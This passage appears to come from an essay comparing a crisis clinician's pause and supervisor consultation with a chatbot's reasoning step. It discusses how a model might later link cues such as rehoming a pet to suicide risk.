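In person or on the phone, a clinician's pause also gives the other person room to go on and lets the clinician hear crying, slurred speech or someone else in the room. A chatbot user who sees a typing indicator, by contrast, will usually wait for the reply.

Clinicians can also use a pause to consult someone else. A 988 counsellor's supervisor, for example, has different experience and may notice something the counsellor missed. A model that checks its own draft has the same training and conversation to work from, so it may repeat its mistake. A different model might catch more, but it would still have no information about the user beyond the text.

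The analogy becomes more useful later in a conversation, when the model has more facts to connect. A user might answer "no" when asked about suicide, then mention six messages later that they have found a new home for their dog. A good counsellor would ask about suicide again, and reasoning might lead a model to do the same.
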